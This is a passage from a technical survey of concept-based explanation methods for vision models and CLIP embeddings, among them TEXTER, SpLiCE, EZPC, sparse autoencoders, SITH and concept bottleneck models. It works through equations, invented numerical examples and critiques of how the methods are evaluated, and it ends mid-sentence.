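Text-to-Concept translates the whole feature vector, including features that had no influence on the prediction. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", which presumably described a large part of the picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses this case to introduce TEXTER, which returned "whisker spots" for the same photograph. TEXTER uses the same kind of affine map with a different input.

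It first measures how much each feature $z_j$ contributed to the score $F_c$ of the predicted class $c$. The measure is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while all the features grow from zero to their actual values:

$$s_j=z_j\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{m}{M}\,\mathbf{z}\big)}{\partial z_j}$$

TEXTER uses $M=100$ steps. If the features feed directly into a linear output layer, the gradient is constant, and $s_j$ is the feature's value multiplied by its weight for the class.

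TEXTER then takes the six features with the highest contributions and generates a new picture, the concept image, that activates them as strongly as possible. If the features for cushions contributed little to "cat", the concept image is unlikely to contain cushions. The affine map translates the concept image's features, instead of the photograph's, into CLIP's space, where TEXTER ranks about 130 candidate phrases. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a model with image input writes 30 from the photograph.

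A vision transformer gave only 11% of the concept images made directly from its features the same class as the original photograph. Individual features in a transformer often mix several concepts, so TEXTER adds a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the features as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. The SAE raised the figure to 99% for the transformer but lowered it from 92% to 83% for a ResNet-50.

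It is harder to show that TEXTER's phrases are the right ones. The paper's main scores measure how well each method's phrases match TEXTER's own concept images, which favours TEXTER. When the phrases are compared with the original ImageNet photographs instead, Text-to-Concept scores higher than TEXTER for all five classifiers.

A more independent test locates each phrase in the photograph, deletes the matching region bit by bit and records the score for the predicted class. A lower average score means the region mattered more to the prediction. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.300 with randomly chosen phrases and 0.308 with Text-to-Concept's. TEXTER also did best for the other four classifiers. Text-to-Concept's scores were close to those of random phrases for most of them, so a phrase can evidently describe a picture well without explaining the classifier's decision.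 However, the test used only 100 photographs, and TEXTER's advantage was small.

The concept image may also show what is typical of the class instead of what is in the photograph. In one example, a classifier labeled a water snake as a stick insect, and TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The paper concludes that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. That may be right, but features that support "stick insect" would tend to produce a picture with antennae regardless of what activated them. To check the explanation, a user could cover the twigs and run the classifier again.

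### Finding sets of concepts that decide a prediction

With a map into CLIP's space and a map back, the user can also change the concepts and see how the target model responds. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* does this to find two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts in the vocabulary are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any concept from it would stop it from having this effect.

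The method translates a photograph's features into CLIP's space, erases the chosen concepts, translates the result back and runs the rest of the target model. One of its three ways of erasing concepts uses a matrix $C$ with the concept vectors as columns. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the translated features and $\mathbf{t}$ the list of desired scores, with 0 for each erased concept and the original score for each of the others. The edited vector is

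$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}(C^{\top}\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t})$$

Multiplying both sides by $C^{\top}$ gives $C^{\top}\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{t}$, so every concept gets exactly the desired score. The inverse exists only if no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, and the paper uses a generalised inverse to cover the other cases.

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ subsets, far too many to test. The search therefore assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, one run of the target model is enough to test whether a set preserves or changes the prediction. Even so, a single image can have hundreds of explanations. The paper looks for those that recur across a group of images, such as all the trucks that a classifier gets wrong. In most of the groups tested, ten or fewer explanations covered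 every image.

For many correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction, and for many deer, "forest" was enough. The classifier may be relying on the background, but harbour photographs usually contain ships, so CLIP's vector for "harbour" probably overlaps with its vector for "ship", and keeping one also keeps part of the other. Some frequent explanations were harder to interpret, such as one for ships that combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Important explanations therefore need checking on real pictures, for instance by comparing ships in harbours with ships on the open sea.

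### Access, cost and lost information

The methods differ in how much access to the target model they require. CLIP-Dissect and Text-to-Concept need only the model's activations for a set of images, which its owner could supply as a file. TEXTER needs gradients through the model back to the pixels.

| Method | Access to the target model | Main cost | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | activations | under 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 | a neuron |
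| SemanticLens | activations, and attributions for cropping | embedding about 30 crops per neuron | a neuron |
| Contrastive labelling | activations | finding a look-alike for each top image | a neuron |
| Text-to-Concept | final features | fitting one affine map | all the features of a picture |
| TEXTER | features and gradients | training an SAE and a map, then 512 optimisation steps per concept image | features behind a prediction |
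| Abductive and contrastive explanations | features, and the ability to run the last layers on edited ones | many runs per picture, with a limit of 10 hours per search | sets of concepts that decide a prediction |

All of these methods take their words from CLIP or a similar encoder, so the choice of encoder affects every label. They behave differently when the target model uses information that the encoder lacks. Suppose all the kit fox photographs in a training set came from one trail camera whose sensor leaves a faint pattern, and the classifier has learned to recognise that pattern. CLIP's embedding probably contains no information about the pattern.

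With neuron labelling, the neuron for the pattern would get a misleading label, such as "desert", or no label. But the user would still have its top images and might notice that they all came from the same camera. Dreyer and colleagues identified their unlabelled ox neurons by looking at the top images, although the gap in that case was in the vocabulary, not the encoder.

A translated feature vector comes with no such images. If the pattern doesn't help to predict CLIP's embedding, the least-squares fit gives it a weight of about zero, and the explanation omits it. If it does help, because the camera stood in a desert, the fit uses it as evidence of a desert, and the explanation includes "desert" instead of the pattern. For the same reason, a high score for "tail" doesn't show that the target model has learned anything about tails, since the map can predict CLIP's score for "tail" from features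 that detect cats.

Translating the target model's features into CLIP's space and back, without erasing any concepts, and counting how often its prediction changes provides a partial check on the two maps. If a prediction changes, the maps have lost something it depended on. The study of abductive explanations left out photographs whose prediction changed at this stage, so its results apply only to the remaining photographs. It also found the least plausible explanations for VGG19, an older network, and suggests that poor maps may be the cause. VGG19 has 4,096 features before its output layer, so a path through CLIP's much smaller space has to discard most of their dimensions.

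## Breaking an image embedding into named concepts

Text-to-Concept and TEXTER rank phrases by scoring each one separately. A fox photograph can score well for "fox", "dog" and "animal", and these overlapping scores don't add up to the embedding. To explain what a CLIP or SigLIP embedding contains, researchers write it as a sum of parts and name the parts. They can choose the words first and solve for their weights, learn directions from data and name them afterwards, or trace the additions the network performs.

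### Solving for a few word weights

SpLiCE, the method of *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, uses a fixed vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, leaving out near-duplicates. It subtracts the image mean from the picture and the vocabulary mean from each phrase, then rescales everything to length 1. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the resulting image vector and let the columns of $C$ be the concept vectors. The ideal explanation uses as few words as possible:

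$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\ \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad \cos(\mathbf{z}, C\mathbf{w})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. Trying every subset of 15,000 phrases is impossible, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\ \lVert C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The penalty on the total weight pushes most weights to exactly zero. A penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.2 to 0.3 leaves between 5 and 20 words on most datasets. SpLiCE rules out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing them improved the reconstruction slightly, but the words then matched human captions less well.

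At the solution, each word with a nonzero weight has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the remainder $\mathbf{z}-C\mathbf{w}$, and each word with zero weight has a dot product of at most $\lambda$. A word therefore gets a weight only if it matches something that the other words haven't covered. In an invented example, a photograph has the embedding $\mathbf{z}=(0.8, 0.48, 0.36)$, and the vocabulary contains the words "fox" $(1,0,0)$, "dog" $(0.96,-0.28,0)$ and "sand" $(0,1,0)$. The third coordinate represents content that no word in the vocabulary describes.

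| Word | Matching score | Weight, λ = 0.2 | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 0.2, no "fox" in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| dog | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| sand | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.44 |

"Dog" has a higher matching score than "sand" but gets no weight, because "fox" already covers what the animal shares with dogs. A larger $\lambda$ also removes "sand", so a word's absence is weak evidence that the thing is not in the picture.

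In the last column, the vocabulary lacks "fox" and "dog" takes its place. The reconstruction has a cosine of 0.93 with the photograph's vector in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the quality of the fit that the right word was unavailable. The name "curly-coated retriever" is too long for the vocabulary, so SpLiCE describes ImageNet's photographs of the breed with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which happens to be a good description. For kimonos, one of the most common words is "doll", although all the photographs show people.

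The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of several concepts together is approximately a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. To test this, the SpLiCE researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average, but the sum had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the true embedding. For joined captions, the similarity was 0.88. These results suggest that addition is a fair approximation for things that lie side by side, but the test doesn't cover an attribute that belongs to only one of two objects.

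The reconstructions also lose much of the original embeddings. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of reconstructions built from 15,000 random directions. The paper attributes this to content in the embedding that is unrelated to meaning, and most tests of zero-shot accuracy support that explanation. With 20 to 35 words per picture, accuracy fell from CLIP's 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397, a set of scenes. It fell more on VOC2007, from 0.92 to 0.83.

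*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* found that SpLiCE lost much more accuracy with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. It divided each dataset's classes into two groups and used the harmonic mean of the two accuracies as the score. SpLiCE scored 0.300 on ImageNet against CLIP's 0.530, and 0.070 against 0.474 on the bird species of CUB. The default settings, which the SpLiCE researchers chose with a different encoder, may not suit ResNet-50. A vocabulary of one- and two-word phrases also fits species names poorly. In the original tests, adding the class names to the vocabulary raised SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet.

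### Splitting a zero-shot score between concepts

SpLiCE's word list describes a picture, but it doesn't directly explain why CLIP preferred one label to another. EZPC, the method introduced in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, splits the label's score. It learns a matrix $A$ with one column $\mathbf{a}_j$ for each concept. For a picture $\mathbf{x}$ and a label $\mathbf{y}_k$, the score is

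$$s_k=\sum_j(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)(\mathbf{y}_k\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)$$

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. Suppose "large ears" has a value of 0.5 for the photograph, 0.6 for the label "kit fox" and 0.2 for "red fox". It adds 0.30 to the score for "kit fox" and 0.10 to that for "red fox", so it favours "kit fox" by 0.20. A concept with negative values for both the photograph and the label also adds to the score, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the concept is present.

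The sum equals $\mathbf{x}^{\top}AA^{\top}\mathbf{y}_k$, so it reproduces CLIP's score only if $AA^{\top}$ behaves like the identity matrix. Using the concepts' text vectors as the columns of $A$ gives an accuracy of only 1.3% on the 80 training classes of ImageNet-100. The average cosine between two of these vectors is 0.69, so their shared component probably dominates the sum. EZPC starts from the text vectors and trains $A$ with two losses. One keeps each column close to its text vector, and the other keeps the label probabilities close to CLIP's. Giving the second loss 100 times its usual weight raised accuracy slightly, but unrelated concepts then appeared among the top ten.

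After training, the columns had an average cosine of 0.65 with the text vectors of their own names. The paper treats this as evidence that the names still apply, but 0.65 alone can't establish that, because it is lower than the 0.69 between two different names before training. The columns may all have moved in a common direction and kept their relative positions, which would leave the names usable. A better test would be to check whether each column is still closer to its own name than to any other.

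With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, EZPC and CLIP chose the same label for 92.92% of photographs on ImageNet-100 and 72.37% on the full ImageNet. Agreement on CUB, CIFAR-100 and Places365 was between 79.9% and 84.0%. For more than a quarter of ImageNet photographs, EZPC would therefore explain a label that CLIP didn't choose. A user can detect these cases by running both and comparing the labels. This is quick, because EZPC takes 5.9 milliseconds per picture and CLIP alone takes 5.8, compared with 339 for SpLiCE. With SigLIP So400m, EZPC lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet-100 (0.878 against 0.880), but the paper gives agreement figures only for ResNet-50.

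Removing the ten largest concept contributions changed 16.9% of EZPC's predictions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the largest terms from a sum always lowers it more than removing random ones. The other 83% of predictions did not change without their top ten concepts, so much of the support for a label often comes from lower-ranked concepts. The label also influences which concepts rank highest. For pictures that EZPC labelled "sea", the top concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", though neither was visible.

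### Learning directions before naming them

Both methods can only use concepts that someone put on the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions from a large set of embeddings. In a common version,

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{Top}_k\big(W(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\text{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $\mathbf{b}$ and the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ to make $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$. The directions have no names at this point. The usual way to name one is to choose the phrase whose text vector has the highest cosine with it.

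In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model that learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings of MS COCO pictures and captions for each model. With SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 directions accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

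They then trained the SigLIP 2 SAE five times with different random seeds and, for each pair of runs, matched the directions as closely as possible. The average similarity of the matched directions was 0.16 overall but 0.92 for the 512 most used. The directions that reappeared in every run stood for common things such as "red" or "two women", while rarely used ones stood for things such as yaks. This is a problem for explanations because the detail that makes a photograph unusual is likely to be represented by a rarely used direction. Before relying on such a direction, a user should check that it reappears when the SAE is retrained with a few other seeds.

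### Text names for directions that only images use

To find out whether pictures and captions use the same directions, Papadimitriou and colleagues computed a modality score for each one:

$$m_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_j]}$$

A score of 1 means that only pictures activate the direction, and 0 means that only captions do. In all four models, most directions scored close to 0 or 1, and these directions accounted for nearly all of the activation. A direction named "dog" after its nearest text vector may therefore never activate for a caption about a dog.

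A direction's name can be right even if only one modality activates it. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each direction to sort embeddings into pictures and texts. Many directions did little better than guessing, so they lie almost at right angles to the modality gap even though only one modality activates them. The cut-off in the SAE can produce this effect. For example, if a direction has a value of 0.55 for pictures of dogs and 0.45 for captions about dogs, and the SAE keeps only values above 0.5, then only the pictures activate the direction, although it represents dogs in both.

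For a direction like this, the nearest text vector is a reasonable first guess. But many of the most active directions did separate pictures from texts well. Their cosine with a phrase depends partly on where the phrase lies along the gap, so a phrase can be the nearest match because its vector lies closer to the images. Centring each modality reduces this problem. It is also sensible to look at the pictures that most activate a direction, as researchers do with neurons in other models.

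Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a way to connect the two sides through use. For an image direction $i$ and a text direction $j$, they compute a bridge score over matching picture–caption pairs:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The score is high when the two directions are active in the same pairs and also point a similar way. For example, a visual direction for surfboards connects to a group of text directions for related descriptions, and the captions that activate those text directions describe it more fully than the single nearest word. A direction for sand could still connect to captions about deserts, because sand and deserts occur together so often.

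Changing how an SAE is trained may also help. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) trains one so that each region of a picture activates directions with related meanings, and reports that this also makes the image and text sides more consistent.

### Coarse and fine directions

An ordinary SAE has a single level of detail, so "animal" and "kit fox" compete for the same few places. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE at several levels together. The name Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls, refers to this design. Its loss is

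$$L=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{k_i}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{k_i}$ uses only the $k_i$ strongest directions and $k_i$ doubles from one level to the next. The strongest directions must give a rough version of the embedding by themselves, and the others refine it. The weights $\alpha_i$ can be equal, or larger for the coarse levels.

For CLIP ViT-L/14 with 6,144 directions, reconstructions from the SAE version that favours the coarse levels had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the original embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied three tests to the names. A phrase must have a cosine similarity above 0.42 with the direction it names, the best match must be at least twice as strong as the second best, and each direction keeps only one phrase. The table compares several kinds of SAE of the same size.

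| SAE | Variance that the reconstruction misses | Directions that pass all naming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sparsity penalty | 0.2% | 8 |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | 0.4% | 29 |
| Top 256 | 1.1% | 134 |
| Top 64 | 17.2% | 238 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 125 |
| Matryoshka, coarse levels favoured | 0.7% | 140 |

The Matryoshka versions combine an accurate reconstruction with a fair number of names, but even 140 names cover only 2.3% of the directions. The names include "smile", "trio" and "germany". The tests are strict. A clear direction for blue could fail because the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which makes its second-best match almost as good as its best. Many of the other 6,004 directions may therefore still mean something to a person. A tool that always prints the nearest word would name all of them without showing which names are reliable. *Evaluating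 the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also warns that measures for monitoring SAE training don't directly test whether the features match meaningful concepts.

The nearest word is least suitable for fine directions, because they often hold only what a coarser direction leaves out. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, address this by naming a fine direction together with its parents. They train a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 directions on the individual patches of CLIP ViT-B/16, after smoothing the features of patches that look alike. About 12 directions are active per patch. Direction $i$ counts as a parent of direction $j$ if it is nearly always active wherever $j$ is, with strong activations of $j$ counting more:

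$$P_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p:\ i,j\ \text{active}} z_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j\ \text{active}} z_{jp}}$$

Working with patches matters here. Cows and fields often share a photograph, so activations for the whole image could make "field" a parent of "cow". The method then chooses the name from the sum of the directions:

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\Big(\mathbf{d}_j+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{parents}(j)}\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b},\ \mathbf{v}_c\Big)$$

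Suppose the parent direction for turtles is $(1,0)$, a child direction is $(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero. The phrase "leather" has the vector $(0.28,0.96)$ and "leatherback turtle" has $(0.8,0.6)$. The child alone has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "leather" and 0.60 with "leatherback turtle". Adding the parent to the child makes "leatherback turtle" the better match, at 0.99 compared with 0.88 for "leather".

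Five people rated each of about 1,000 directions for consistency, based on its top images with the active regions marked. They judged more than half of the directions mostly or completely consistent. The directions' names were also closer to the words people chose than randomly drawn names were, but this is a weak test, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could be improved.

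A direction correctly named "dog" may respond to a patch of fur or to the whole scene, and the name doesn't show which. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) distinguish the two by cropping a picture twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. The overlapping patches have identical pixels, so a direction that depends on local content should stay active in the same places. For each direction, they measure how far the activation moves between the crops and average this over its top five images. According to Ro and colleagues, the directions in CLIP whose activations stay in place carry fine spatial detail, while those whose activations move carry information about the whole image. A heat map for one of these unstable directions is therefore poor evidence of where the concept is.

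### Adding up layers, heads and patches

An SAE approximates the embedding with a sum that it has to learn. CLIP's vision transformers already compute the embedding as a sum. Alongside the patches, the network carries a summary vector to which each layer adds the output of its attention heads and of a feed-forward network. At the end, a matrix $P$ maps the summary into the shared space. If the normalisation steps are folded into the neighbouring matrices, the embedding before rescaling is

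$$f(I)=P\Big[\mathbf{t}_0+\sum_{l}\Big(\sum_h\sum_i a_{lhi}\,W_{lh}\,\mathbf{x}_{l,i}+\mathbf{m}_l\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_0$ is the starting summary vector, and $\mathbf{x}_{l,i}$ is the input to layer $l$ at position $i$, which is either a patch or the summary. The attention weight $a_{lhi}$ determines how much that position contributes to head $h$, the matrix $W_{lh}$ determines what it contributes, and $\mathbf{m}_l$ is the output of the feed-forward network.

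Since a matching score is a dot product, it splits in the same way. The dot product of the text embedding of "large ears" with each term is the amount that one head added to the score from one patch. These amounts include only each head's direct contribution. A head in an early layer can also change what later heads receive, and that effect is counted under the later heads.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method for naming these terms, TextSpan, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt. TextSpan runs a large set of images, such as ImageNet, through CLIP, collects the outputs of each head and finds the phrases that align with them. Several heads turned out to specialise, for example in colours, numbers or geographic locations. With such labels, a user could report that most of a photograph's score for "red scarf" came from a colour head.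 But a label like "colours" covers the whole head and doesn't identify the part that handles red. The label also depends on the images used, so a head that specialises in something rare in ImageNet may get a misleading description.

### Reading concepts from the weights

Gentile and colleagues avoid both problems by naming parts of a head from its weights, without any images. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to the matrix $W$ of each head:

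$$W=\sum_r\sigma_r\,\mathbf{v}_r\mathbf{u}_r^{\top},\qquad W\mathbf{x}=\sum_r\sigma_r\,(\mathbf{u}_r\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_r$$

The head measures how far its input points along $\mathbf{u}_r$ and adds that amount of $\mathbf{v}_r$, scaled by $\sigma_r$. SITH maps each output direction $\mathbf{v}_r$ into the shared space with $P$ and corrects for the modality gap in the same way as SpLiCE. It then builds a short list of phrases with non-negative weights. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the part of the direction still to be explained and $S$ is the set of phrases already chosen, the next phrase is the one with the highest value of

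$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{v}_c+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_s$$

The first part rewards phrases that match what is left, and the second rewards phrases similar to those already on the list. With $\lambda=0$, the lists reconstructed the directions well but often mixed unrelated phrases. Simply taking the most similar phrases produced coherent lists that missed much of each direction.

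Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head. The phrases assigned to one direction in the last layer included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Those for another direction, three layers earlier, included "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggest the number two. A language model rated the sets of phrases as coherent, but the selection rule already favours similar phrases. In a better check, the researchers retrieved the photographs closest to each direction from a set of 12 million and used a model with image input to judge whether they fitted the phrases. Agreement was high, particularly in the last layer.

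Editing the weights gives further evidence. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the researchers removed the directions whose phrases described backgrounds.

| Directions or heads removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| directions chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

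The names were evidently accurate enough to find directions that carry background information. Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task added at most one percentage point on three datasets, one each of flowers, aircraft and textures. Suppressing directions named with sexual or violent phrases barely improved the retrieval of safe images for unsafe text queries, from 29.3% to 29.5%.

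SITH describes what a head can add, not what it added for a given image. To explain one image, a user would still have to run it through CLIP and compute $\sigma_r\sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{u}_r\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)$ for each direction. If this number is negative, the head added the opposite of $\mathbf{v}_r$, which the phrases for $\mathbf{v}_r$ don't describe.

### The part of a score that has no name

The sum over heads and patches leaves nothing out, although some of its terms may have no good name. In Gentile and colleagues' tests, even 50 phrases didn't reproduce every direction perfectly, but replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions barely lowered zero-shot accuracy. EZPC's contributions add up exactly to its own score, so whatever they miss appears as a difference between EZPC's output and CLIP's. SpLiCE and SAEs leave a remainder $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.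 This remainder is tiny for the Matryoshka SAE, but most of the directions in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ lack a reliable name, so a user should count them as unnamed along with the remainder.

An average over a dataset doesn't reveal whether the remainder matters for a particular prediction. Because the score is a dot product, the user can work that out:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}=\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

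If the user keeps "fox" and "sand" for the invented photograph $(0.8,0.48,0.36)$ but refits their weights without the penalty, the weights become 0.80 and 0.48. The remainder is $(0,0,0.36)$, and the reconstruction has a cosine of 0.93 with the photograph. In this example, the label "kit fox" is $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and "red fox" is $(0.8,0,-0.6)$.

| Part of the photograph | Score for "kit fox" | Score for "red fox" | Difference |
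|---|---|---|---|
| "fox" | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| "sand" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remainder | 0.29 | −0.22 | +0.50 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.42 | +0.34 |

"Fox" and "sand" describe the photograph correctly and account for most of its embedding. But "fox" adds more to the wrong label's score than to the score for "kit fox", and "sand" adds equally to both. CLIP therefore chooses "kit fox" only because of the remainder, the part of the embedding not covered by the named concepts. An explanation of that choice should list the remainder and its contribution alongside the named concepts.

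## Building a classifier that decides through named concepts

When researchers explain a model after training, the concepts they name may account for only part of a decision. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this by predicting the class from concept scores alone. However, a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

### From hand-made labels to matching scores

The first CBMs needed people to label the concepts in every training picture. CUB, the usual test set, has these labels for 312 attributes in 11,788 bird photographs, but few other datasets have them. CLIP made the labels unnecessary. A language model proposes phrases for each class, CLIP scores every picture against every phrase, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, got their phrases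 by asking GPT-3 which visual features would distinguish a class in a photo.

LaBo, the method of *Language in a Bottle* (2022), uses CLIP's matching scores directly as the bottleneck. By default it uses 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB. Across 11 datasets, it was on average 1.5% more accurate than a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the image features. Its advantage was largest with few training images.

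*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extended the idea to vision models other than CLIP. The method trains a linear concept layer on the other model's features so that each unit's activity across the training pictures follows CLIP's scores for one phrase. This reverses CLIP-Dissect, which searches for a phrase to fit an existing neuron. After training, the classifier no longer needs CLIP.

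### One bird from scores to species

Let $s_j$ be the standardised score of concept $j$ on a photograph. The score for class $k$ is

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,s_j$$

and training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_{k,j}|W_{kj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{k,j}W_{kj}^2\Big)$$

The first part of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the layer is called sparse. Here is an example with invented numbers for a photograph of a northern cardinal, with $b_k = 0$. The example compares the cardinal with the scarlet tanager, another red bird, which has black wings and no crest.

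| Concept | Cosine | Standardised score | Weight, cardinal | Weight, tanager | Adds to cardinal | Adds to tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red body | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| pointed crest | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| black wings | 0.22 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| yellow belly | 0.21 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| webbed feet | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
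| Total | | | | | 5.0 | 0.9 |

"Red body" adds most to the cardinal's score, but it adds just as much to the tanager's, so the classifier tells the two apart by the crest and the low score for black wings. A low score can therefore count in favour of a class, and published explanations usually write such a concept as "NOT black wings". "Webbed feet" has an above-average score, which is probably an error, but it doesn't affect the decision because its weights are zero.

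### What followed the early versions

Language models propose some phrases that no picture can show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, mention one such phrase, "loud music", among the label-free model's concepts. They replaced CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text, and dropped every phrase that the detector could not locate in any picture.

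Other researchers take the concepts from the vision model instead of a language model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP embeddings and has a language model with image input name each direction from the pictures that activate it most. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) build M-CBM by applying an SAE to the features of the classifier they want to replace, without using CLIP. GPT-4.1 names each direction and then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures.

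In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) built a concept-based classifier that needs no training. They collected about 5 million noun phrases from image captions. For each image, their method retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the highest CLIP scores, rebuilds the image embedding as a sparse weighted sum of the phrase embeddings, and compares that sum with the embeddings of the class names. Average accuracy over 12 datasets was 54.3%, against 53.7% for CLIP without concepts. They suggest that the small gain arises because the rebuilt embedding is made of text embeddings and so lies closer to those of the class names.

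### Two linear layers make one

High accuracy looks like evidence that a CBM has good concepts, but simple algebra shows why it may not be. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the $d$ features of a picture, $W_c$ the concept layer and $W_F$ the class layer. The class scores are

$$W_F(W_c\,\mathbf{z}) + \mathbf{b} = (W_F W_c)\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b} = W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

This is a linear probe on the features. Standardising the concept scores doesn't change this, because the class layer can absorb the shift and the scale. The calculation doesn't use the names of the concepts.

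The bottleneck still restricts $W$ if there are few concepts, since each class's weights must be a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$. Suppose an image has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the concepts "pizza" and "aqueduct" measure $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. If a linear probe scores some class as $3z_1+z_2$, that score equals twice "pizza" plus once "aqueduct". Any other pair of weights can be built from the two concepts in the same way. Once $W_c$ has $d$ linearly independent rows, the CBM can copy every linear probe exactly, whatever the concepts are called.

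Srivastava and colleagues worked out what happens with fewer. If the $k$ concept directions are random, the expected squared error in copying a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ satisfies

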